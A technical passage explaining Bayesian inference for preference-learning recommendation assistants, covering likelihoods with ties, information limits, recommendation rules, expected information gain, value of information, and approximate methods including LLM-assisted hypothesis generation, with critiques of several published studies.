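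This is unnecessary with five rounds and 624 hypotheses, but it becomes important when an assistant keeps a long history for each user. With the hard-choice likelihood, an eliminated hypothesis stays eliminated, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and adding any finite number leaves it unchanged.

### Ties

When m flights tie for the highest reward, the simulated users in the flight task pick one of them at random, so the likelihood of each should be 1/m. The formula that Qiu and colleagues print instead gives a likelihood of 1 if the choice is consistent with the reward function and 0 if it isn't. For a user with a two-way tie, both flights get a likelihood of 1, so the probabilities of that user's possible choices add up to 2 instead of 1.

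In the small example, suppose we replace flight C with D (0.4, 0.9), which takes as long as A but costs more. All three users who want a low price now like A best, and (0, 1), who only wants a long flight, is indifferent between A and D. If the traveller picks A, the correct likelihood is 1/2 for (0, 1) and 1 for the other three, so the posterior is 1/7 for (0, 1) and 2/7 for each of the others. Without the 1/m, all four users get 1/4, and the probability that the traveller wants a low price is 75% instead of 86%. Choosing A over an equally long but more expensive flight is evidence about price, and leaving out the 1/m loses part of that evidence.

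Ties are most common for users who care only about the number of stops, which has just three possible values. If those values are equally likely, there are 27 equally likely combinations for three flights. The best value appears once in 15 of them, twice in 9 and three times in 3, so 12 of the 27, or 4 in 9, have a tie for best. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one tie is 95%. Leaving out the 1/m would typically give these users about six times too much weight compared with someone who never had a tie.

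Ties between flights probably have little effect on the Bayesian Assistant's average accuracy. Only four of the 624 users care about stops alone, and someone who cares only about price faces a tie in about 13% of sets. The softmax likelihood needs no correction for ties, because it gives flights with equal rewards equal probabilities at every β. If m flights tie for the highest reward, the probability of each approaches 1/m as β grows.

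The film recommender in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* leaves its probabilities unchanged when users say they have no preference. This can discard useful evidence. If the assistant offered only flights A and D, which differ only in price, and the traveller sincerely had no preference, only the two users who ignore price would remain possible. But people also say they have no preference when they know too little about the options or want to move on, so ignoring the answer is safer unless the designer has a model of when people give it.

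### Why the Bayesian Assistant still makes mistakes

The Bayesian Assistant updates its probabilities exactly, but it still recommends the wrong flight on 42% of new option sets after one round and 19% after five. Most of these mistakes come from a lack of evidence, which we can measure in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

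A choice among three flights gives at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of information, so five choices give at most 7.92. Identifying one of 624 equally likely users would take log₂ 624 = 9.29 bits. However, 80 pairs of users always choose alike, and the assistant doesn't need to tell apart the two users in each pair. This removes one bit for each of those 160 users, or 0.26 bits on average across all 624. Identifying the user's type therefore takes about 9.03 bits, so even five maximally informative choices would leave the assistant 1.1 bits short on average.

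The actual shortfall is larger, because a choice carries the full 1.585 bits only if all three flights are equally likely to be picked. In the small example, the probabilities for A, B and C are 3/8, 4/8 and 1/8, so the choice carries 1.41 bits on average. Later choices carry less because the assistant can partly predict them. After one round, the Bayesian Assistant predicts 58% of choices correctly. Fano's inequality limits choices this predictable to an average of 1.40 bits each, so five rounds provide at most about 7.2 bits, which is 1.8 bits too few. After five rounds, accuracy is 81%, and a sixth choice would add at most 0.9 bits.

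The assistant can often recommend the right flight without knowing exactly who the user is. After the traveller in the small example picks A, elimination leaves three possible users: (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1). If the next flights are (0.1, 0.8), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), all three users want the first, so recommending it is certain to be right. If the next flights are (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1), the user who cares only about price wants the first and the other two want the second. The best recommendation is then the second flight, which will be wrong a third of the time. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy is an average over easy sets like the first and hard ones like the second. It can reach 58% after a single choice because the remaining users tend to agree on which flights are good.

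Even an assistant that knew the user's weights would make some mistakes, because nobody can predict how a user will break a tie at random. If a user cares only about stops and the three values are equally likely, such an assistant would match the user's picks on 76% of random option sets. Qiu and colleagues found that the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy varied considerably between users, though this variation shrank over the rounds.

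To test directly how much the evidence matters, they drew 5,000 random option sets in a separate experiment and selected among them by how much the user's choice would raise the probability of the user's true reward function. When the selected sets were highly informative, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy after five rounds was almost perfect. The updating procedure was the same in both tests, so the lower accuracy in the main test must come mainly from less informative sets of flights.

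This is consistent with the limit of 7.92 bits, which is an average over users and applies to flights selected without knowing who the user is. An unusual choice can reveal much more than 1.585 bits. If the traveller in the small example picks C, only one of the eight possible users remains, which is 3 bits of information. Qiu and colleagues knew their user's weights, so they could look for option sets in which that user would make such a choice. An assistant doesn't know the weights and can only look for sets that are likely to be informative given the users it still considers possible.

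## Choosing what to recommend and what to ask

Bayes' rule leaves the assistant with a probability for every reward function, but the user needs a flight. The assistant still has to turn the posterior into a recommendation, and there are several reasonable ways to do that:

- *Most-probable-user rule*: find the reward function with the highest posterior probability and recommend the flight that scores highest under it.
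- *Posterior-mean rule*: recommend the flight that scores highest under the posterior average of the reward functions, as the Bayesian Assistant does.
- *Most-likely-choice rule*: for each flight, work out the probability that the user would choose it, taking all the reward functions into account, and recommend the flight with the highest probability.

The most-probable-user rule ignores most of the posterior. Suppose that in the small example, the traveller's preferences are (-1, 0) with probability 0.4, (-1, 1) with probability 0.3 and (0, 1) with probability 0.3. The next flights are (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5). The most probable user wants the first flight, so the rule recommends it and is right 40% of the time. The other two possible users both want the second flight. The posterior-mean and most-likely-choice rules recommend that flight and are right 60% of the time.

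In the flight task, the most-probable-user rule often gives no clear answer because the reward functions left after elimination are all equally probable. Qiu and colleagues used the most probable reward function only in a side experiment, where they trained a language model to state it.

### Why the average is enough

When the reward is linear in the weights, there is a short proof of Ramachandran and Amir's result that the posterior mean gives the highest expected reward. Let D stand for the choices so far and θ̄ for the average of the weights under the posterior. For any flight o,

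$$\mathbb{E}[r(o;\theta)\mid D] = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,\theta^{\top}\phi(o) = \Big(\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,\theta\Big)^{\top}\phi(o) = \bar\theta^{\top}\phi(o)$$

Every flight's expected reward therefore equals its score under the average weights, so the flight with the highest score also has the highest expected reward.

Recommending a flight therefore takes very little computation. Once the assistant has updated its 624 probabilities, it needs only four averages to rank any set of flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the assumption that preferences for different features are independent, but the proof doesn't depend on that assumption. Even if travellers who like cheap flights also tend to like long ones, the average of each weight is enough to rank the flights.

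The averages of the unknown parameters are enough to choose a recommendation if the reward is linear in those parameters, even if it isn't linear in the features. For example, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives every outcome its own unknown utility, with no formula connecting them.

Planning for the average value of an unknown number can fail when the reward doesn't depend linearly on that number. Suppose a traveller's budget is equally likely to be $200 or $600. A $390 flight is worth 0.6 if it is within budget, a $190 flight is worth 0.5, and a flight over budget is worth nothing. An assistant that plans for the average budget of $400 recommends the $390 flight, which has an expected reward of 0.3. The $190 flight is within either budget, so its expected reward is 0.5.

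### When the best recommendation is not the likeliest choice

The flight with the highest expected reward can differ from the one the user would most probably choose. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.6 to the weights (-0.5, 0), a weak preference for low prices, and 0.4 to the weights (0, -1), a strong preference for short flights. The flights on offer are X (0.2, 0.8), Y (0.5, 0.1) and Z (0.9, 0.9).

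| Flight | Reward for (-0.5, 0) | Reward for (0, -1) | Expected reward | Probability that the user chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | -0.10 | -0.80 | -0.38 | 60% |
| Y | -0.25 | -0.10 | -0.19 | 40% |
| Z | -0.45 | -0.90 | -0.63 | 0% |

The average weights are (-0.3, -0.4), so the posterior-mean rule recommends Y, while the most-likely-choice rule recommends X. The user loses 0.15 if the assistant recommends Y when they wanted X, and 0.70 if it recommends X when they wanted Y. An assistant that books the flight itself should therefore pick Y, even though Y is probably not the user's favourite, while an assistant that earns a point for each correct guess should pick X.

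Qiu and colleagues give the Bayesian Assistant the posterior-mean rule but score it on correct guesses. An assistant with the same posterior and the most-likely-choice rule would be at least as accurate on average, because it picks the flight with the highest probability of being right from every option set. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy is therefore not strictly an upper bound, or "the best performance that we can possibly expect from any system", as they describe it.

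The two rules can disagree in the flight task. Suppose the first three flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheapest. The average weight on price becomes negative and the other three averages stay at zero, so the Bayesian Assistant will recommend the cheapest flight in any new set. Suppose the next set has one flight with price 0.4 and duration 0.5, and two with price 0.5 and durations 0 and 1, all with the same departure time and number of stops. The assistant recommends the first. But anyone who cares about duration at all prefers one of the other two, because the flights differ much more in duration than in price. The recommended flight has less than a 20% chance of being the user's favorite, and each of the others has about a 40% chance.

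I would expect such cases to matter less as the rounds go on, since the remaining users increasingly want the same flights.

The score of 81% after five rounds is therefore probably close to the maximum, but it comes from one good strategy and has not been proven to be the maximum, so a language model that scored slightly higher would not have beaten Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues measure agreement with the Bayesian Assistant separately from agreement with the user. On a set like X, Y and Z, a model that sensibly guessed X would lose a point for agreement with the Bayesian Assistant.

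### The scale of the weights

Another weakness of the posterior mean is that it depends on the size of each user's weights, which hard choices can't reveal. If the weights in the example above change from (-0.5, 0) to (-1, 0) and from (0, -1) to (0, -0.5), both users still make the same choices from any set of flights. But the average is now (-0.6, -0.2), which gives X an expected reward of -0.28 and Y one of -0.32, so the recommendation changes from Y to X.

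A softmax likelihood can distinguish these users only if we assume that people who choose more consistently also care more, which may not be true.

Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote that averaging utilities requires calibrating the possible utility functions against each other, and suggests that worried readers think of utility as money. Boutilier (2003) later points out that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and examines when these decisions make sense. Money helps if every possible user prefers lower prices, because the designer can then fix the price weight at -1 and express the other weights as amounts the user would pay. This doesn't work for users in the flight task who ignore price or prefer to pay more.

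With the hard-choice likelihood, the most-likely-choice rule avoids the problem because it uses only each user's favourite flight. But it treats recommending a flight the user likes almost as much as being just as bad as recommending a terrible one.

### How much an answer is expected to reveal

An assistant that can choose which flights to show, or ask a question in words, needs a way to compare the possible questions. *Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user:

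$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[P(\theta\mid D)] - \sum_a P(a\mid q,D)\,H[P(\theta\mid a,q,D)]$$

Here q is a question, a is a possible answer and H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H[P] = -\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain and log₂ n when n users are equally likely. After the traveller in the small example picks A from (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), elimination leaves (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1) with a probability of 1/3 each, so the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

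Suppose the assistant next shows the flights (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5). The (-1, 0) user picks the first and the other two pick the second. The choice identifies the user with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 it leaves two equally likely users, which is one bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.58 - 2/3 = 0.92 bits. If the assistant instead shows (0.1, 0.2), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.8), each user picks a different flight, so the choice always identifies the user and the gain is the full 1.58 bits.

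These gains fall to 0.32 and 0.61 bits if the same three equally likely users choose less carefully, following the softmax formula with β = 5. An unpredictable answer is useful only if it depends on what the user wants. The assistant is now less sure which flight the user will pick from the first set, but much of the added uncertainty is about the user's mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues found informative sets of flights using a measure that requires knowing the user's true reward function. An assistant that doesn't know this function can average the measure over its beliefs about the function, which gives the expected information gain.

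### How much an answer is worth

Learning more about a user doesn't necessarily lead to a better recommendation. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the decision that follows:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_a P(a\mid q,D)\,\max_o \mathbb{E}[r(o;\theta)\mid a,q,D] - \max_o \mathbb{E}[r(o;\theta)\mid D]$$

The first term is the expected reward if the assistant asks first and then recommends the best flight given the answer. The second is the expected reward if it recommends a flight immediately. If the assistant's probabilities are correct, the value of asking is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Asking is worthwhile if this value outweighs the user's time and effort.

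Suppose the same three users are equally likely and the assistant must recommend one of three flights, (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8) or (0.9, 0.1). The second flight has the highest expected reward, 0.133. If the assistant knew who the user was, it would recommend the first flight to user (-1, 0) and the second to the others, for an expected reward of 0.267. Knowing the user would therefore increase the expected reward by 0.133.

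The table compares three questions the assistant could ask before making this recommendation. For each question, the assistant shows the user three other flights and sees which one they pick. The last column is for a different decision, between (0.1, 0.8), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2).

| Flights shown as a question | Expected information gain | Value for the first decision | Value for the second decision |
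|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2), (0.9, 1.0), (0.3, 0.8) | 1.58 bits | 0.133 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.9), (0.3, 0.5) | 0.92 bits | 0.133 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.8), (0.5, 0.4) | 0.92 bits | 0.100 | 0 |

The question that yields 1.58 bits is no more valuable than the one below it. Its extra information separates (-1, 1) from (0, 1), but those users want the same flight, so the recommendation doesn't change. The last question yields as many bits as the middle one but is less valuable, because it separates (0, 1) from the other two and leaves the assistant unsure whether the user wants the first flight or the second.

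None of the questions has any value for the second decision. All three users want the flight at (0.1, 0.8), so the assistant will recommend it whatever the answer is.

A question's value also depends on how recommendations are scored. If the assistant were scored by its number of correct guesses instead of by the user's reward, the last question would be worth nothing even for the first decision, because the assistant has a 2/3 chance of guessing right with or without it.

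Value of information is the better guide when the assistant knows which decision is coming, as in the prenatal testing program of Chajewska and colleagues, where there was only one decision to make. When many different decisions may follow, as with the 100 new option sets in the flight task, the assistant would have to average the value of information over all of them. Expected information gain is then a convenient substitute, because almost any detail about the user might matter for some later decision.

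### Looking further ahead

The formula for the value of information assumes that the assistant will ask one question and then decide. This can make the assistant stop asking questions too early, because some answers are useful only in combination.

Boutilier illustrates this with seven possible outcomes. The first six form a ring, in which two neighbouring outcomes have utilities between 0.9 and 1 for the user and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. For each pair, one decision leads to either of its two outcomes with equal probability. A seventh decision leads to the seventh outcome, which is safe and has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

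The safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75. If the assistant knew the right pair, it could get 0.95. But asking whether the user likes a particular outcome leaves at least two possible pairs. If two remain and the assistant bets on one, it gets 0.95 if right and 0.5 if wrong, because the two pairs share an outcome. The average is 0.725, which is worse than the safe decision. Since no single answer changes the decision, every question has zero value, and an assistant that looks only one step ahead asks nothing.

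With reliable answers, two or three questions would be enough to identify the pair. Boutilier set the cost of a question at 0.02, so the assistant would spend at most 0.06 to gain 0.20. To find such plans, Boutilier treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step, the assistant either asks a question, which changes only its beliefs, or makes a decision, which ends the conversation. The value of holding beliefs P is

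$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d \mathrm{EU}(d,P),\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,V(P_a)\Big]\Big\}$$

EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, c(q) is the penalty for asking question q, and P_a stands for the beliefs after answer a. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Because V also appears on the right-hand side, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that might follow it.

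Solving this equation is difficult. If an assistant considers five questions with three answers each, looking four questions ahead requires evaluating 15⁴ = 50,625 sequences of questions and answers. The flight task allows about 10.6 billion sets of three flights, so evaluating all of them even one step ahead would be impractical.

Boutilier approximated V in advance, so the assistant could choose its next question in a few hundredths of a second. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this preparation took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. Looking one step ahead remains common because it is much simpler, although it can miss plans like the one above.

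### Asking by recommending

An assistant can sometimes ask and recommend at the same time by showing several options. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, compare two ways of valuing such a set. Its value as a recommendation is the expected reward of the option the user picks from it, while its value as a question is the expected reward of the best option the assistant could recommend after seeing that pick.

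Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if a user always picks their favourite option, the best set of k recommendations is also the best question with k options for an assistant that looks only one step ahead.

This is because the assistant can turn any question into a set of recommendations by collecting the options it would recommend after each possible answer. A user shown this set can pick the option the assistant would have recommended after their answer, or a better one, so recommending the set is worth at least as much as asking the original question.

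In the first decision above, recommending the second flight alone gives an expected reward of 0.133. If the assistant shows the first two flights and lets the user choose, the expected reward is 0.267, as high as with perfect knowledge. The assistant also learns from the choice whether the user's preferences are (-1, 0).

The options with the highest individual scores usually don't make the best set of recommendations, because they may all suit the same kind of user. If users choose according to the softmax formula, the best set of recommendations is still nearly the best question to ask. Using it as the question also saves computation. In a test with 506 options, an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best recommendations. An approximate method took 0.05 seconds.

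### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

All these calculations require a likelihood for every possible answer, which is hard to write down for questions in ordinary language. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the missing quantities, without any of the extra training that other researchers use to teach models to ask good questions. Before each turn, their method goes through these steps:

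1. The model estimates a probability for each hypothesis from the conversation so far. For flights, it might estimate how likely the user is to want a lower price, want a higher price or not care.
2. The model proposes questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. For each hypothesis, the model predicts how the user would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the probability of each answer.
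4. For each possible answer, the program adds the answer to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates the value of each question and subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise makes its decision.

Step 4 replaces Bayes' rule with a new estimate from the language model. Bayes' rule guarantees that the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, average out to the current beliefs. The model's estimates may not, so a question can look valuable only because the model becomes more confident whatever the answer is.

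Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the model had to guess which of 100 animals the user had in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient had, for a reward of 10. The third was flight recommendation, and the fourth was online shopping with details such as size or colour removed from the request.

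The alternatives to the value-of-information method were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model determine when to stop, or to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one pair of example conversations, a 90% threshold took 17 questions to finish the animal game, while the value-of-information method reached the right answer after eight. In the diagnosis, the threshold method stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information method asked 13 and identified the right one.

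Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or exceeded the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count seems to treat small shortfalls as matches, since the method falls short in at least five conditions in the printed scores, three of them by small margins. The two large shortfalls came when Gemini played the guessing games with a high penalty for each question. At a penalty of 0.10, the method scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored -0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. An assistant with correct probabilities would not, on average, score worse than one that asks nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions.

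The flight results were more consistent. The model received a user's choices from five rounds, with eight features per flight, and could then ask questions before recommending one of three new flights. The score was the reward of the recommended flight minus a penalty for the questions, so it isn't comparable with accuracy in the flight task of Qiu and colleagues. Choosing questions by their value of information is meant to improve this score.

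| Model and cost per question | Asking nothing | Best alternative | Value of information | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.07 |

The method came first in all four conditions, by 0.02 to 0.04. Its main advantage was needing fewer questions. Before penalties, GPT-4.1 earned a reward of 0.36 while asking about one and a half questions on average, the same reward as when it always asked four.

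For flights, GPT-4.1's estimates of the value of its questions were still too low. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 0.25. It would have scored 0.28 if it had acted as though the penalty were only 0.01, because the additional questions improved the recommendations by more than the added penalty.

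## When there are too many hypotheses to list

An exact update goes through every reward function on the list, so the number of multiplications per round is hypotheses × options × features. The number of hypotheses grows about fivefold with each new feature, so it soon becomes the largest of the three factors.

| Features | Reward functions | Multiplications per round, three options | Memory for the probabilities |
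|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 624 | 7,488 | 5 kilobytes |
| 8 | 390,624 | 9.4 million | 3 megabytes |
| 12 | 244 million | 8.8 billion | 2 gigabytes |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 760 terabytes |

A laptop can easily handle eight features and can still manage twelve. With about 15, the probabilities alone take up roughly 240 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. With 20, a machine that does ten billion multiplications a second would need almost a week for each round.

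Shopping and conversation don't come with a list of hypotheses. If a hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, nobody can write down all the possible paragraphs, let alone say how likely each reply would be under each of them.

### One distribution per feature

A simple way to save memory is to store a separate distribution for each feature. With 20 features and five possible weights for each, that takes 100 numbers instead of 10¹⁴. To get the probability of a whole reward function, the program multiplies the probabilities of its weights, as if they were independent.

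In the small example, the traveller picks A from (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), which leaves three equally likely users. A price weight of -1 then has probability 2/3, as does a duration weight of 1. If the traveller next picks the second flight from (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5), only the users with weights (-1, 1) and (0, 1) remain.

| User | Exact, after A | Factored, after A | Exact, after both choices | Factored, after both choices |
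|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 0) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| (-1, 1) | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | dropped |
| Mean price weight | -0.67 | -0.67 | -0.5 | -0.67 |

After the first choice, the factored version assigns probability 1/9 to the user who cares about nothing, whom the designer had excluded. But this doesn't affect the posterior-mean rule's recommendation, because the average weights are still right.

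The error appears at the second step because the factored version treats the two weights as independent. The traveller picked A because they like low prices, long flights or both. The second choice shows that they like long flights, which is enough to explain why they picked A, so the probability that they also like low prices should fall from 2/3 to 1/2. In the factored version it stays at 2/3, because evidence about duration doesn't change the estimate for price.

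This can change the recommendation. Given flights at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.8), an assistant using the exact averages would recommend the second, which has an expected reward of 0.45 against 0.40 for the first, but with the factored averages it would recommend the first.

The order of the choices now matters too. If the same two choices arrive in the opposite order, the factored version ends with a mean price weight of -0.57 instead of -0.67. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) notes the same order-dependence in assumed density filtering, the general method of approximating the posterior after each observation and then discarding the data. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) describes a remedy that refines the approximation for each observation in light of the others, which requires the assistant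 to keep the user's earlier choices.

Small errors of this kind don't always build up. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (2013) proved that when a program tracks a randomly changing system with a simplified belief, each change shrinks the expected difference between the exact and simplified beliefs by at least a fixed proportion, because both beliefs lose some information about the past. If a user's preferences are fixed, that proportion is zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee any shrinkage. An assistant that assumed a 5% chance of completely new preferences each round would shrink the expected difference by at least 5% each round, but it would also lose good evidence.

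A designer can also keep some of the connections, for example by storing price and duration as a pair and treating only the other features as independent. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) points out that the usual advice for choosing such groups aims at accurate probabilities rather than good decisions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instead summarises each user by a hidden variable and learns from other people how that variable relates to each preference. An answer about one preference then changes the predictions for all the others.

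Separate distributions save memory, but updating them exactly still takes a long calculation. Whether a user would pick flight A depends on all the weights together, so an exact update of even one feature's distribution generally requires going through the combinations of weights.

### Working with a sample

A program can draw a sample from the posterior instead of going through every reward function. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, the program starts with any reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as a slightly higher weight on price. It compares the current and proposed reward functions by multiplying each one's prior by the likelihood of all the choices so far. If the proposed one is more probable, the program moves to it, and if it is half as probable, the program moves with probability 1/2. In the long run, the program visits each reward function in proportion to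 its posterior probability. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out of the comparison, so the program never has to sum over every reward function.

With 20 features and five rounds of three flights, 10,000 steps take about 3 million multiplications. Sampling introduces random error. For a true probability of 50%, an estimate from 1,000 independent samples is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and making it ten times as precise takes 100 times as many samples. Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

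A more serious problem is that the program can get stuck near one peak of the posterior. This is unlikely with linear rewards, a softmax likelihood and a bell-shaped prior, because the posterior then has a single peak. But if the traveller might be either a student on a strict budget or a manager who needs flexible tickets, the posterior may have two peaks with almost no probability between them. A program that moves in small steps may find only one of them.

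*Particle methods* are better suited to a conversation because they don't restart after every choice. The program draws, say, 1,000 reward functions (the particles) from the prior. After each choice, it multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that choice under that reward function. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, the program copies them and discards the rest, but copying doesn't create new hypotheses. If each choice ruled out two thirds of the particles, only about four distinct ones would remain after five rounds, and the user's true reward function might never have been drawn. Programs therefore usually change the copies slightly.

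The particles can also be descriptions in ordinary language. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps five written hypotheses about what a user wants from a chatbot. A language model scores the candidate responses under each hypothesis, and the program gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the user's selection. The language model also revises the hypotheses as evidence comes in, which keeps the program from running out of distinct ones. But if the model uses a selection to revise a hypothesis and the program then uses the same selection to weight it, that selection is counted twice.

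### Finding the closest simple belief

Variational methods turn the update into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. After every choice, the program looks for the member q of that family that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(c_t\mid\theta,O_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_\theta q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$$

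The first term is higher when q puts more probability on reward functions that make the observed choice likely. The second penalises moving away from the previous belief. If the family contains the result of applying Bayes' rule to that belief, the maximum is exactly that result. Otherwise, the maximum is the member of the family closest to that result in KL divergence. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick et al., 2013) develops this kind of recursion for data that keeps arriving, using each approximate posterior as the next prior.

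KL makes the result too confident because it becomes infinite if q gives any probability to a hypothesis that the evidence rules out. After the traveller in the small example picks A, a factored belief can't give probability to all three remaining users without also giving some to (0, 0), so the closest allowed belief leaves out one of the three. Two beliefs are equally close. The first treats a preference for a low price as certain and leaves duration open, and the second treats a preference for a long flight as certain and leaves price open. If the program settles on the first and the traveller is really (0, 1), it has permanently ruled out the traveller's true preferences. A softmax likelihood makes this less extreme.

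The film recommender in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* shows how much this can reduce accuracy. A user's taste consists of eight weights with ten possible values each, or 100 million combinations. The variational program approximates the distribution over these combinations with a separate bell curve for each weight. After ten questions, it recommended the user's favourite among 40 unseen films 41% of the time, compared with 56% for a particle version that used the same rule for choosing questions. The variational program's mistakes were mostly mild, since it scored 92.9 out of 100 on a measure of how highly the user ranked the recommended film, against 96.5 for the particle version.

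### Dividing the work with a language model

All these approximations still need someone to specify the possible preferences and the likelihood. In a hybrid design, a language model supplies some of these parts and ordinary code does the updating.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to propose hypotheses. They tested the method on the game of 20 Questions, where the hypotheses are things the other player might have in mind. Before each question, the program goes through these steps:

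1. The language model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses that might fit the answers so far.
2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the earlier answers would have been. The program removes the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is too low.
3. The program gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability.
4. The model proposes several questions and predicts the answer to each under every remaining hypothesis.
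5. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

For the last step, Choudhury and colleagues use an equivalent form of the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[P(a\mid q,D)]-\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid D)\,H[P(a\mid\theta,q)]$$

This form needs only the predicted answers, so the program doesn't have to calculate a new posterior for each one. The second term penalises questions whose answers would be uncertain even if the program knew which hypothesis was true, such as whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal.

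Choudhury and colleagues avoided a full Bayesian update because it would require too many calls to the language model. Their program therefore treats hypotheses that barely pass the check the same as those that fit perfectly. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won with 100 targets in each category.

| Category | Model asks freely | Question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | BED-LLM | BED-LLM without the check |
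|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45 | 83 | 93 | 25 |
| Celebrities | 45 | 63 | 86 | 52 |
| Things | 34 | 40 | 64 | 19 |

Across six models, the average win rate was 37 percentage points higher with BED-LLM than when the same models asked questions freely. The last column shows how much the check in step 2 matters. Without it, the language model keeps proposing hypotheses that contradict earlier answers, so the information gain calculation starts from the wrong beliefs.

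Choudhury and colleagues also had the program ask simulated users five questions about their taste in films and then recommend ten. The recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that chose its questions freely. The advantage was clearest when a different kind of language model played the user, which is encouraging because real users won't answer as the program's own model predicts, although the ratings also came from a language model.

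Likelihoods from a language model can be unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried explicit Bayesian updating for predicting events. When asked directly how strongly a piece of evidence favoured one outcome over the other, the model gave inflated answers that often pointed in the wrong direction. Scoring the evidence separately under each outcome worked better. The program can also shrink every likelihood towards 1, so that a series of overconfident judgements doesn't add up to near certainty.

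*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) relies more on the language model, which reads an informal description of a problem and writes many different probability models for it. Ordinary inference software fits each one to the data, and the final answer is a weighted average of the results. This reduces the risk of relying on one badly chosen hypothesis space, but it doesn't correct an assumption that all the models share.

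The roles can also be reversed, so that the language model does the inference and ordinary code makes the decision. Qiu and colleagues asked language models to rate the user's preference for each flight feature and fed the resulting distributions into the posterior-mean rule. Accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but fell from 37% to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They warn that treating the features as independent is a strong assumption. The assumption does little harm here, because the rule uses only the averages and the model rereads all the choices each time instead of updating a factored belief.

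### Keeping the statistics outside the language model

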